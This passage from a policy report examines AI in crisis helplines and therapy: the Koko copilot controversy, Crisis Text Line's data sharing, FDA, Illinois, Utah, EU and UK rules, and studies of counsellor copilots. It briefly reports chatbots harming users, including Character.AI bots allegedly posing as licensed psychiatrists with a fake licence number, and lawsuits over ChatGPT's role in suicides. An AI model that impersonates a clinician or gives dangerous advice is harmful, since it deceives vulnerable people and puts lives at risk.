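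Individual accounts conflict. In *Telephone in the dark*, a post on a personal blog, rob137 (2026) describes giving GPT-4 the Samaritans guidance on active listening and then playing a caller. The model did better than most of the volunteers the blogger had met, but the blogger was not in distress and knew the listener was software. In *AI is fundamentally unable to replace human mental health workers* (2026), from EFPSA, a European federation of psychology students, a crisis-text volunteer recalls relying on example messages out of nervousness. After a texter asked if they were talking to a bot, the volunteer began to write more personally.

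*When Help Isn't Fully Human* (Neville, 2025), an essay for the Social Science Research Council, cites a survey published in 2022 about Lifeline, a major Australian crisis service. The public and Lifeline's own users overwhelmingly preferred a real person, and roughly half of those surveyed said that knowing about automation would put them off getting in touch. Attitudes may have changed since then, and people don't always do what they say they would when they need help.

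In *Are you an AI?*, Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) studied what users wrote in 75,777 WhatsApp conversations with an Indian crisis helpline between 31 May 2024 and 31 March 2025. Trained human counsellors conducted all of them without AI assistance. The researchers used a language model to find conversations in which the user suspected AI, and to label what prompted the suspicion and what followed.

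The model identified 1,157 such conversations, or 1.5% of the total. The monthly share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025. At the example helpline, 2.6% would mean 260 users a month, or almost nine a day. Suicidality was among the concerns in 28% of the conversations with suspicion and 16% of all conversations. The gap may be partly because, in many other conversations, it never became clear what the user wanted help with.

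Of the 1,157 users who suspected AI, 250 (about 22%) explicitly preferred a human and two preferred AI. Most of the rest expressed no clear preference. People who ask "are you a bot?" are probably more likely than average to care about the answer, and people who would rather talk to software may never text a helpline. The figures therefore show that some people in crisis care a lot about who is replying, but not what share of all users would refuse AI.

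The suspicions often followed unanswered questions, repetitive or impersonal replies and long delays, all of which can come from an overworked human. Some may have been prompted by the helpline's automated opening messages, which the researchers didn't separate from the counsellors' own. A copilot might reduce these problems by helping counsellors answer faster, but it might increase suspicion if everyone's replies began to sound alike.

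### Koko's copilot

The argument that staff-facing AI is low-risk because users never use it directly is too simple, since they can still receive text it drafted. In October 2022, Koko, an American peer-support service, tested a tool that let members replying to requests for help get a draft from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and then edit, send or reject it. The tool worked much like a helpline copilot, except that peers rather than trained counsellors checked its drafts.

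Koko's co-founder Rob Morris described the results of a test covering about 30,000 messages in a January 2023 Twitter thread, *We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people*. Recipients rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than those written by humans alone, and response times halved to well under a minute. Koko still withdrew the tool. Morris wrote that "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work".

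Many readers concluded that Koko had deceived vulnerable people. Morris then told Gizmodo, in *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, that by "people" he had meant himself and his team. He said that Koko had explained the AI to users when they joined, and that each assisted message carried a note saying it was "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". *Discord's Kokobot triggers an ethics controversy* reports instead that users stopped rating the messages highly after they learned how Koko had produced them.

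The two versions support opposite conclusions. If Morris's clarification is right, recipients could see the label and still preferred the assisted messages, and the people who disliked the tool were its makers. In the other version, knowing about the AI removed the benefit. Neither version is conclusive, because the test wasn't a controlled comparison. Members accepted the offer of a draft about half the time, and they may have done so for posts that were easier to answer.

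Most of the criticism concerned consent. Koko neither sought nor received approval from an ethics board, and Morris told New Scientist that the experiment was exempt from informed consent (*Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot*, 2023). The psychiatrist John Torous told Gizmodo that anyone using technology outside the standard of care should "overly disclose" what they are doing. In *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns*, the ethicist Art Caplan said it was unclear what Koko's users had known, and called the test highly unethical if they hadn't known or consented. Checking each message lets a counsellor correct errors, but it doesn't address these objections because the counsellor can't consent to an experiment on the user's behalf.

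### Crisis Text Line and Loris

With Loris.ai, the users didn't receive any AI output. Crisis Text Line had founded Loris as a for-profit company to make software that helps customer service staff deal with upset customers. It shared conversation data with Loris after removing identifying details. Neville explains that Crisis Text Line didn't sell the data but would share in the company's profits to help fund its crisis service.

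After Politico reported the arrangement in January 2022, Crisis Text Line defended it in *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters*. It said that its software removed names, addresses, phone numbers and other identifying details, and that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a watchdog, had called it "a model steward of personal data". EPIC (2022) replied that its earlier support had been for academic research, and that commercial use of the messages crossed an ethical line however thoroughly they were scrubbed. A commissioner at the US telecoms regulator wrote to ask Crisis Text Line and Loris to stop, citing doubts about consent and the possibility that messages could be traced back to individuals (Carr, 2022). Popular Science's *One of the biggest suicide prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices* reports that Crisis Text Line ended the sharing that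 evening and asked Loris to delete the data.

Better scrubbing could reduce the chance that someone identifies a texter, but it wouldn't answer EPIC's objection that people had written those messages to get help. Risk tiers based on who sees an AI's output would not have revealed the problem either. A service therefore has to ask separately where each tool sends conversation data and what the supplier may do with it. This applies to a tier 1 quality-scoring program as much as to a chatbot, since the program may process every conversation.

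Counsellors can create the same problem on their own. Neville interviewed Crisis Text Line volunteers and found that some used ChatGPT to proofread messages or look up mental health topics. One pasted excerpts from real conversations into it to get suggested replies. This could happen even at a helpline that bans chatbots entirely. An approved copilot with strict data terms might be safer than a ban that volunteers ignore, though it would also bring AI into many more conversations.

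### What to tell users

When a user at the Indian helpline suspected they were talking to an AI, the counsellor usually reassured them, for instance by promising that they weren't. In Shah and colleagues' study, 55% of the 975 users who received reassurance became less suspicious and another 28% moved on. In the other 182 conversations, the counsellor returned to the user's problem without answering directly, and just over half of those users kept pressing, became frustrated or left. Responses weren't assigned at random, so some of the difference may reflect which users the counsellors faced, but a direct answer seems the better choice.

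Those counsellors could truthfully say that no AI was involved, but a counsellor with a copilot would have to qualify that claim. Child Helpline International tells helplines to be open about their use of AI and to answer honestly when a child asks whether they are talking to a real person. An honest answer might be, "I'm a person. I sometimes use software to suggest wording, and I read everything before I send it." The last part has to be true, which is another reason to care whether counsellors read the drafts.

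Neville describes a "transparency dilemma", in which disclosing the use of AI can reduce trust, while hiding it risks greater harm if users find out later. Shah and colleagues cite earlier work in which people rated messages less favourably when they suspected AI, whether or not they were right. Even if the law didn't require disclosure, it would be a mistake for a helpline to say nothing about a copilot that improves its replies, because users who feel deceived may not come back the next time they are in danger. Trans Lifeline, which supports transgender people, avoids the dilemma by promising that machine learning doesn't shape its support.

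Consent requires more than disclosure. Crisis Text Line linked to its terms when people first made contact, but the terms were 50 paragraphs long, according to The Waltonian's *The Crisis Text Line responds to scrutiny over sharing data with for-profit*. Few people in crisis will read that much. After the controversy over its data sharing, the organisation acknowledged that its terms should be easy for anyone in crisis to understand, Silicon Republic reports. A short notice helps, but users also need a real alternative. If declining the chatbot means waiting an extra hour, agreeing to it isn't much of a choice. A service can reasonably include safety checks and ordinary record-keeping in its basic offering, and ask for consent to research or commercial use separately, after the crisis.

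### People no counsellor reaches

The main argument for user-facing AI is that many people have no counsellor to talk to. Child Helpline International's *Regulating digital spaces for child safety* acknowledges that calls to child helplines too often go unanswered. Samaritans' panel of people with experience of suicide or self-harm said that chatbots are always available, can feel less judgmental and may be "better than nothing" at night. Child Helpline International also accepts that AI can give children an easy way to discuss things they wouldn't raise with a human.

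Many people already use chatbots for mental health support. According to KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist*, OpenAI engineers told the psychiatrist Thomas Insel that 5% to 10% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million users relied on it for this purpose. That would be 40 to 80 million people, though the figure is second-hand. In a poll by KFF, a health research organisation, about three in ten Americans aged 18 to 29 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice in the previous year. Uninsured adults were roughly twice as likely as insured adults to use AI tools. Nearly 60% of adults who asked a chatbot about their mental health had not followed up with a professional.

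When a helpline refuses to run a chatbot, some of the people it turns away will use a general one that the helpline can't monitor. Suppose 500 people a month give up on the example helpline before a counsellor is free, and a chatbot talks to them instead. At 20 messages each and Tessa's failure rate, ten of the 10,000 messages they receive would be bad. Whether this is better than offering no chatbot depends on how much good the other 9,990 messages do, and on whether those 500 people would otherwise have turned to a friend, another helpline or nobody.

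This is a much better argument for adding a chatbot than for replacing a helpline with one. NEDA was closing a service that reached nearly 70,000 people a year, so a volunteer was a realistic alternative to Tessa until NEDA removed that option. People may also trust a helpline's chatbot more than ChatGPT because it carries the helpline's name. Samaritans therefore wants the government to shorten waiting times so that people don't have to use AI as a last resort, which would be a better solution but wouldn't help people who are already waiting.

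### Kleinman, Greely and Levenson

The argument from unmet need raises the question of what would justify removing the human. Arthur Kleinman told the American Academy of Arts and Sciences that nothing would. He points to the lack of evidence from real outcomes and argues that AI hasn't been shown to evaluate its own work without bias. He also cites primary care research in which AI that did adequately on multiple-choice questions did badly in real conversations between doctors and patients. He would like to use AI to measure the quality of clinical care, but never to replace a clinician's judgement.

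His evidence supports "not yet" better than "never", since he expects AI to improve. The argument about self-evaluation is a good reason to have independent humans judge the results, but they could do that by reviewing a trial without joining every conversation. The position is more persuasive as a rule for helplines today, because a charity with no research staff can't easily tell when the evidence is good enough, and a supplier will probably say that it already is.

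Hank Greely thinks a human could sometimes make an AI's results worse by interfering, but he wants AI's promoters to prove that it does at least as well without one. He admits that "as well" is hard to define when an AI is safer but less effective, or cheaper but less safe. Tessa illustrates a further difficulty. Its promoters had evidence from a clinical trial, but the trial tested the decision tree, and Cass then added a feature it had not covered. Under Greely's standard, promoters should have to prove their case again after any change that affects what users read, which would be slow and expensive for software that suppliers update every few months.

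The psychologist Robert Levenson questions our fear of machines. People tend to give too much weight to shocking events and too little to how often they occur, and human therapists get tired and lose concentration. He expects some users of mental health AI to attempt suicide or become violent without the software detecting it, and he wants researchers to compare how often that happens with AI and with human therapists. By this standard, we can conclude little from Tessa's 25 or so bad messages until we know how often NEDA's 200 volunteers gave harmful advice.

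He is right that a single terrible case can't settle the question, but the comparison he wants is difficult to make. Suppose that counsellors at the example helpline cause serious harm in one conversation in 10,000. To be 95% confident that a chatbot does no worse, the helpline would need about 30,000 chatbot conversations without serious harm, because at the counsellors' rate there is only a 5% chance of getting that far without any. Those conversations would take up three months of its entire traffic. If one harm occurred, the number needed would rise to about 47,000. The helpline would also have to find out what happened to people afterwards, which is hard when they can stop replying at any point.

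Levenson also asks whether a human should sometimes be required to have an AI in the loop. Supervisors rarely check therapists' work once training ends, so software that reviewed recorded sessions for signs of suicide risk might catch what a tired therapist missed. He asks whether any client would then want a therapist who worked without it. Some of the people who texted the Indian helpline might, and a lower error rate wouldn't necessarily change their minds. Even if a service one day had good evidence for its chatbot, it could still let them wait for a counsellor and offer the chatbot to those who would rather not wait.

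## What law and professional rules require at each tier

Before a service lets people choose between waiting for a counsellor and talking to a chatbot, it has to check whether it is allowed to. Like the tiers, several laws treat staff-facing AI more leniently than user-facing AI, but they distinguish the two differently. US medical device law depends partly on whether the person reading the AI's output is a licensed professional, and Illinois law on whether the AI takes part in therapy.

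### Decision support for professionals

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to help diagnose, treat or prevent a disease or other condition. In 2016, Congress removed some software from that definition through the 21st Century Cures Act. The exclusion that matters most here is section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which covers software that supports clinical decisions. The agency's latest guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains its four conditions, and software must meet all of them:

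- It doesn't process medical images, or signals from a diagnostic test or a system that measures the body.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
- It gives a health care professional recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition, or supports such recommendations.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

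Software that makes recommendations to patients or their caregivers can't meet the condition about professionals, however simple or accurate it is, so FDA treats it as a device.

Helplines have trouble meeting the same condition. FDA counts people as health care professionals if a state or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified them to administer health care. That includes psychologists and clinical social workers, but not most crisis line volunteers. A copilot for volunteers therefore doesn't qualify for the exclusion, even though only staff see its drafts. That doesn't automatically make it a medical device, because its maker would also have to intend it for diagnosis or treatment. A helpline could argue that supportive conversation is neither, but the argument would be much weaker if the supplier advertised that its copilot recognises depression.

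Phone lines may face device rules that text lines avoid, since typed messages aren't obviously a medical signal. One of FDA's examples of a device is software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of people coughing or reciting sentences. Software that checks a caller's voice for signs of depression looks very similar. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that Kintsugi, which makes such software, told FDA's advisers it was about to apply for authorisation.

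The software also has to offer recommendations rather than directives. FDA used to classify software as a device if it gave a single answer instead of a list of options. It now says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* calls this change significant but a bit confusing. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that FDA has kept many of its existing policies and hasn't fundamentally deregulated the field.

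### Whether the professional can check

The condition about independent review comes closest to requiring a human in the loop. FDA illustrates it with two programs that rank treatments using a database of clinical studies. FDA wouldn't regulate the first as a device. It ranks chemotherapy drugs, gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The second ranks treatments for depression but provides neither the full reports nor the closest matches, so FDA would regulate it.

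A reference tool that links every answer to a source has a good chance of meeting this condition. A copilot is less likely to meet it, because a language model can't identify the study behind each sentence. FDA accepts other ways of explaining the software, including a plain description of its data and test results, but a counsellor can learn little from these about why the copilot suggested a particular reply.

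Software for urgent decisions fails the condition because, FDA reasons, automation bias gets worse when people have no time to consider other information. Software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts a professional is therefore a device. So is a program that predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours, although FDA wouldn't enforce the rules against a similar program that estimates longer-term risk. By this reasoning, software that warns a counsellor of imminent suicide risk is probably a device if its maker intends it for medical use. This is consistent with placing queue ordering in tier 3.

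The guidance isn't binding, and it covers what the software enables, not what staff do with it. A program could show every source clearly and keep its exclusion even if busy clinicians approved its recommendations without reading them, so the exclusion isn't evidence that a service's human check works.

Note-taking tools face the lightest requirements. FDA's *Step 6*, part of an online guide for software makers, lists patient summaries among the functions that count as supporting a professional. FDA's *Step 2* describes a separate exclusion for software that provides administrative support to a health care facility.

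### FDA's advisers on AI therapy

FDA doesn't enforce its rules against all patient software. Its 2022 list of exceptions included apps that give people with diagnosed depression or anxiety a "Skill of the Day". A chatbot that conducts therapy goes much further than these apps. When FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025, the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none that used generative AI for mental health.

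FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot that treats major depressive disorder in adults who aren't in therapy. Patients would use it alone at home. According to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), members wanted a professional to evaluate each patient first and agree on a plan in case symptoms got worse. They suggested a one-tap button for reaching further help, and wanted the label to include crisis information and warnings about overuse.

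The agency then asked how the answers would change if the company sold the chatbot without a prescription. The committee thought this was significantly riskier, even for people who already had a diagnosis, and would consider it only for mild depression. It was more worried about a chatbot that diagnosed people by itself, and most worried about one that diagnosed and treated several conditions. Members also wanted stronger evidence before children or adolescents used such a product.

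The change from prescription to over-the-counter sale is the most informative comparison, because the software stays the same and only the professional's involvement changes. It suggests that the committee was cautious about more than the quality of the AI. Members also discussed requiring trials to show that an autonomous version does as well as one with human involvement, which is close to Hank Greely's standard. But the committee only advises FDA, and a company can't tell from its views on a hypothetical product what evidence the agency would accept for a real one.

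Later that year, FDA cleared a product that its maker, UpDoc, describes as the first medical software with a patient-facing language model. The law firm McGuireWoods dates the clearance letter to 23 December 2025, six months before UpDoc announced it. *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, by the law firm Steptoe, attributes the clearance to keeping the model away from the decision. A therapy chatbot can't easily copy that approach, because the conversation is the treatment. FDA is also running a pilot in which it refrains from enforcing some device rules, and Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* lists a behavioural health app from SonderMind among the participants. The app is meant to accompany other care, not replace it.

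### What Illinois allows

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (2025) took effect on 1 August 2025. It permits licensed professionals to use AI for two kinds of work, and makes them fully responsible for the results:

- Administrative support includes scheduling, billing and drafting messages about logistics that contain no therapeutic advice.
- Supplementary support includes preparing therapy notes, finding referrals and analysing anonymised data for trends.

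The Act also prohibits a licensed professional from letting AI do any of the following:

- make independent therapeutic decisions
- interact directly with clients in any form of therapeutic communication
- generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans without the professional's review and approval
- detect emotions or mental states

Illinois law defines therapeutic communication broadly enough to include reassurance, empathy and feedback on behaviour, which creates serious legal difficulty for between-session chatbots. A chatbot can remind a client about Thursday's appointment, but it may break the law if it responds kindly when the client says they are dreading it.

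Reply drafts are harder to classify. A therapist who edits and sends a draft hasn't let the AI interact directly with the client. But the Act permits only two kinds of AI work, and both exclude therapeutic communication. On a strict reading, the AI may not draft a comforting reply even if the therapist checks every word. The rule on treatment plans suggests otherwise, since it implies that AI may write something as consequential as a treatment plan if the professional approves it. A cautious practice in Illinois would limit its copilot to logistics until the regulator or a court settles the question.

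The ban on detecting mental states has no exception for human review. Software that flags suicidal messages for a therapist arguably breaks the ban, though a lawyer could say the software detects risky words rather than a state of mind. The law is stricter than the tiers, which allow such software if someone on shift can overrule it. The ban may protect clients from crude emotion scores, but it could also stop therapists from getting a warning about a message they haven't read.

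The Act's consent rule applies only when AI provides supplementary support and the session is recorded or transcribed. The therapist must then tell the client in writing that the practice will use AI, and for what purpose. The client must agree in writing and can withdraw that agreement. Accepting general terms of use that mention AI among unrelated matters doesn't count, so agreeing to a document like Crisis Text Line's 50-paragraph terms wouldn't be enough. The rule doesn't cover a therapist who writes rough notes from memory and has AI tidy them up, although a good therapist would probably tell the client anyway.

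Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation sets the amount after a hearing, based on the harm and the circumstances.

The Act applies less clearly to helplines. It exempts peer support, which it defines as non-clinical help from people with lived experience of mental health conditions or of recovery from substance use. A service like Koko might qualify, so the copilot that caused a scandal in 2023 could be legally safer in Illinois than one that a licensed therapist checks carefully. A crisis line whose volunteers have no such experience would have to argue that it doesn't provide therapy. The Act's list of licensed professionals also omits physicians, so the position of psychiatrists is unclear.

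The ban may also make it harder to gather evidence about chatbots. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would create a limited exemption for clinical research, on the grounds that studies with proper safeguards needn't weaken consumer protection.

### Other states

Nevada's Assembly Bill 406, also from 2025, resembles the Illinois law. It bars companies from offering AI programmed to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it, and it limits therapists to using AI for administrative tasks. According to Steptoe, Rhode Island followed Illinois and banned AI therapy in June 2026.

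Utah's House Bill 452 (2025), by contrast, allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI, and restricts what companies may do with the information people share. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Mental Health Therapists* (2025) discusses chatbots that therapists recommend to current patients, including ones that help with therapy homework and ones that administer talk therapy. Under this guidance, the therapist should obtain informed consent, find out what the chatbot can't do in an emergency and monitor the conversations regularly.

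The Utah advice also covers staff-facing tools. Under it, therapists should review AI-generated text thoroughly before relying on it, and disclose when AI has contributed to a record or a message. The same advice would apply to a copilot's drafts. The document treats AI-assisted assessment of suicide risk as a use with benefits and risks to weigh, whereas Illinois may forbid it.

Illinois protects people from bad chatbots but also keeps them from using good ones, while Utah relies on therapists to monitor conversations that they may not have time to read. Because the Illinois Act covers therapy offered to the public in that state, a text line that serves several states would need to know where each texter is or apply the strictest rules to everyone.

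### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, whether staff or users see the output. A care tool can qualify in two main ways. It may be a medical device that needs certification by an outside body, or its purpose may be on a list of sensitive uses that includes triaging emergency patients and prioritising emergency calls. Software that ranks a helpline's texters by suicide risk could qualify either way, depending on its purpose and whether the helpline counts as an emergency service.

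Article 14 of the Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject or reverse its output, and stop the system. They don't generally have to approve each output, so a human on the loop can be enough. A separate rule requires all chatbots, high-risk or not, to tell people that they are talking to AI unless this is obvious.

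The EU's 2026 Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July, postponed the high-risk duties. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A European helpline that buys a triage tool before the duties apply would be wise to have the contract require a way to override and stop it.

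In the United Kingdom, how a product is regulated depends mostly on what it is for. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) distinguishes general wellbeing tools from medical devices. *Government Guidance for Counsellors Using AI Tools*, an explainer from the training company Counselling Tutor, reports that an app may be a device if it claims to diagnose, monitor, treat or prevent a mental health condition, however informal its presentation. It adds that a wellbeing app means something different when a counsellor recommends it or makes it part of therapy. The counsellor then has to ask what the app is designed to do, what evidence supports it and where the client's data goes.

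### Professional rules

Professional bodies fill some of the gaps, though breaching their advice doesn't usually have the same consequences as breaking the law. In its 2025 ethical guidance on AI, the American Psychological Association expects psychologists to be open with clients about the tools they use and to remain responsible for the final decision. Vaile Wright, who spoke for the association at the FDA's November meeting, warned that AI scribes, which write up sessions for the therapist, may develop towards diagnosis. A practice could then be using a diagnostic tool that it had bought and checked as a note-taker.

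The National Counselling and Psychotherapy Society (NCPS), a British professional body, has six principles for AI mental health tools, which are mostly about user-facing products. NCPS's *Principles for Relational Safeguards in AI Mental Health Tools* asks that they be:

- time-bound, with sessions that open and close
- supportive, offering things like journalling but not treatment plans
- adjunctive, meaning that they accompany therapy and don't replace it
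- transparent about their limits and the assumptions in their design
- respectful of users' autonomy, including the choice to opt out and delete data
- safeguarded, with a route to real human help when risk is high

The time limit may be the most contentious. NCPS wants people to have space to practise skills without the software, which makes sense for someone between weekly appointments. But members of Samaritans' panel valued chatbots because they are available at night. A coach could respect the principle by ending its exercises after 20 minutes, and offer a helpline number at any hour so that people can still get help.

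### Three uses under the same rules

The table applies these rules to AI that summarises sessions for notes, drafts replies for staff, or talks to clients between sessions. The entries are interpretations, not legal advice, and the details of a product could change any entry.

| Rules | Note summaries | Reply drafts | Between-session chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device law | Probably not a device | Uncertain, especially for unlicensed volunteers or urgent decisions | A device if meant to treat a condition, though FDA doesn't always enforce the rules |
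| Illinois, for licensed therapists | Allowed, with written consent if the session is recorded or transcribed | Allowed for logistics, doubtful for emotional support | Prohibited if it engages in therapeutic communication |
| Utah's advice to therapists | Consent, and thorough review by the therapist | Consent, review, and disclosure that AI helped | Consent, an emergency plan and regular monitoring |
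| EU AI Act | Rarely high-risk | High-risk mainly if the tool is a certified medical device | The same, and it must disclose that it is AI |
| UK device rules | Probably not a device if it only records | Depends on whether the supplier claims a medical purpose | May be a device if it claims to treat or monitor a condition |
| NCPS principles | Optional, and open to the therapist's review | The therapist's judgement comes first | Limited sessions, no treatment plans and a route to human help |

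Almost everywhere, the rules are lightest for note summaries and strictest for the chatbot, matching the order of the tiers. The law is least certain for reply drafts, because legislators and regulators mostly wrote rules for software that either informs a professional or talks to a patient, and a copilot that drafts replies does some of both.

### The wellness label

A company can avoid many of the rules for therapy chatbots by saying its chatbot isn't for therapy. FDA has a separate policy for low-risk general wellness products, which it revised in January 2026. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* advises makers who want to qualify to keep their claims, design and marketing strictly about wellness and avoid features that imply diagnosis or medical management. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* notes that even a reference to a disease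 can bring a product back under FDA oversight. A chatbot marketed as a treatment for depression is therefore a medical device, while one marketed as a way to unwind may escape review, even if both run on the same model and would give the same reply to someone who felt hopeless.

Illinois leaves a similar gap, because its Act exempts self-help materials that are available to the public and don't purport to offer therapy. The legislature may have been thinking of books and worksheets, but a chatbot company could try to use the exemption too. Utah's law is harder to avoid because it also covers chatbots that a reasonable person would believe can provide therapy, whatever the company claims.

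At FDA's November meeting, Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes the chatbot Ash for stress and relationship problems, said that well-designed wellness products are low-risk and that existing rules deal with the main dangers. Ash repeatedly tells people that it can't diagnose them. Diana Zuckerman, president of the health research organisation NCHR, replied in effect that the categories overlap, since a vulnerable person can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. She also doubted that people who avoid therapy would heed a warning.

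Zuckerman's argument is stronger for tools that let people type whatever they like, because users can stray from the intended topic despite the label. Hull's is stronger for tools with a narrow script, such as a breathing exercise, where there is little chance of dangerous advice.

The label can also have a perverse effect. In Illinois, a client might be free to download a wellness chatbot and discuss their depression with it alone, while their therapist could break the law by offering the same chatbot and reading the conversations, even though supervised use is surely safer. A legislature could fix this by allowing supervised use under strict conditions, as Utah's advice does, or by applying the ban to any chatbot that behaves like a therapist.

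Courts and consumer regulators can still act against products that avoid device rules. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI for the unauthorised practice of medicine, alleging that its chatbots posed as licensed psychiatrists and that one gave an invalid licence number. Steptoe also reports that the Federal Trade Commission has ordered seven companies to provide information about their companion chatbots, and that a dozen lawsuits over ChatGPT's role in suicides and other mental health harms are proceeding together in San Francisco. Lawsuits may deter companies, but they usually begin after someone has been hurt.

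A crisis line invites people to get in touch about suicide, so it can't plausibly claim that its chatbot is a wellness product meant only for relaxation. Even if careful wording kept the chatbot outside every device rule, it would still need the tier 4 safeguards, because the people texting it may still be suicidal.

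## Designing tools that only counsellors and clinicians see

A tool that only staff see avoids many of the rules for chatbots, on the assumption that a counsellor or clinician will catch its mistakes. How likely they are to do so depends partly on design choices about who calls up the AI, how much of the work it does, what staff must do before its output takes effect, and what the software records. The copilot on the Indian WhatsApp crisis line is a good example of these choices because researchers have studied both what counsellors thought of it and what they did with its drafts.

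### The copilot on the Indian crisis line

The helpline, which is free and open day and night, added the copilot to its chat software on 8 March 2025. The copilot drafts replies on request. More than 200 counsellors have been given access to it, and it has supported over a million of their messages.

Pham and colleagues interviewed 20 counsellors, shadowed eight during live conversations and surveyed 56. They also collected 94,209 messages that 108 counsellors sent while using the copilot in its first seven months. That averages about 870 messages each, but use was very uneven. Of the 28 counsellors they interviewed or shadowed, two had requested more than 10,000 drafts by March 2026 and seven fewer than 100.

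In the survey, 55 of the 56 counsellors called the copilot helpful or extremely helpful, and 89% said they would probably keep using it. These figures probably overstate its appeal, because the survey went only to counsellors who had used the copilot for at least a month, which excludes anyone who tried it and quickly gave up. Three of the five possible answers about helpfulness were also degrees of "helpful". Only 54% agreed that switching to the copilot fitted their approach to counselling.

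Counsellors valued the tool mostly for its help with wording. About 84% said it helped them structure their sentences, and 79% said it reduced their stress. Some also used it to catch things they might have missed. One recalled a draft that drew attention to the absence of a client's husband, which changed the counsellor's whole view of the case. This is a small example of what Robert Levenson suggested when he asked whether a human should sometimes have an AI in the loop.

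The most common complaints in the open-ended answers were that drafts were repetitive (23%), sounded robotic (21%) or missed the context (18%). Some counsellors said the copilot suggested coping techniques before the user had finished explaining the problem. Others found the drafts less accurate when they had several chats open, which is when they most needed help. In interviews, 70% said they used it less after users asked whether they were talking to an AI.

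Eleven counsellors said the copilot helped most with conversations about suicide and self-harm, and eight said it helped least with them. Only nine of the 20 counsellors with less than six months' experience thought it helped keep users safe, compared with six of the seven who had more than three years. These groups are small, but the difference makes sense. An experienced counsellor can use a draft as a checklist and see at a glance whether it contains a useful safety question, but a new counsellor has to work out whether the draft is any good while someone in danger waits. These answers are a reason for helplines to hesitate before giving a copilot to their newest volunteers first.

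### What counsellors changed in the drafts

The edits are better evidence than the survey because they record what counsellors did. Pham and colleagues compared each draft with the message the counsellor sent, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how many words and phrases two texts share. They excluded pairs that scored above 0.9, which typically differed by a punctuation mark or a word or two, and messages for which the counsellor had rejected the draft. This left 27,778 messages with substantial edits, or 29.5% of the total.

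The other 70.5% is not an approval rate, because it includes both drafts that counsellors sent unchanged and drafts they discarded and replaced with their own writing. At the extremes, counsellors either sent about seven in ten drafts unchanged, or discarded about that many and rewrote almost every draft they used. Pham and colleagues write that counsellors frequently accepted the suggestions, but they don't give separate figures.

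They then had a language model label the edits, and checked a random sample of its labels by hand. One message could have several labels.

| What the counsellor did | Share of edited messages |
|---|---|
| Deleted a question | 55.0% |
| Removed an expression of empathy | 33.5% |
| Changed a question | 25.7% |
| Made the message more specific | 16.5% |
| Added an expression of empathy | 7.5% |

Counsellors volunteered empathy more often than any other benefit in the survey, yet they removed it more than four times as often as they added it. The reason may be that the drafts tend to follow a formula. In one example, the draft has a sympathetic line for a person who feels blamed all the time, followed by a question about what they would like to focus on next. The counsellor keeps the sympathy and cuts the question. This pattern makes a decent reply once, but a user who gets it ten times in a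 row may feel that nobody is listening.

Most of these edits concern style and pace. No label covered corrections of dangerous or false statements, so the analysis can't show how often the copilot wrote something harmful or how often counsellors caught it.

Pham and colleagues also didn't measure user outcomes, so their work can't show whether users were better off. They mention earlier work at the same helpline in which counsellors with a copilot did better on 23 measures of counselling quality. That is encouraging, but a well-written message doesn't always help the person who reads it. A trial in Kenya later showed that better clinical notes don't always mean better outcomes for patients either.

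### Who calls up the tool

The Indian copilot produces a draft only when a counsellor asks for one. This keeps it out of conversations where the counsellor doesn't want it, and lets the counsellor think first. But it helps only counsellors who know they need help. A counsellor who has missed a hint about suicide has no particular reason to ask for a draft.

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tried both approaches. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year under supervision. Its AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read a clinician's notes and point out possible mistakes. The first version, from February 2024, gave feedback when the clinician pressed a button. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*).

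The second version runs by itself whenever the clinician finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the list of medications. It responds in one of three colours:

- Green is a tick that means it has no concerns.
- Yellow is a bell that the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

An automatic tool needs grading like this because clinicians soon ignore one that interrupts them about everything. Penda decided that missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, should always trigger a red alert. Early versions also showed red when the patient's history was incomplete. Those alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required too much change in how the clinics worked, so Penda relaxed the threshold. It added the green tick because clinicians who saw nothing waited in case a warning was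 coming.

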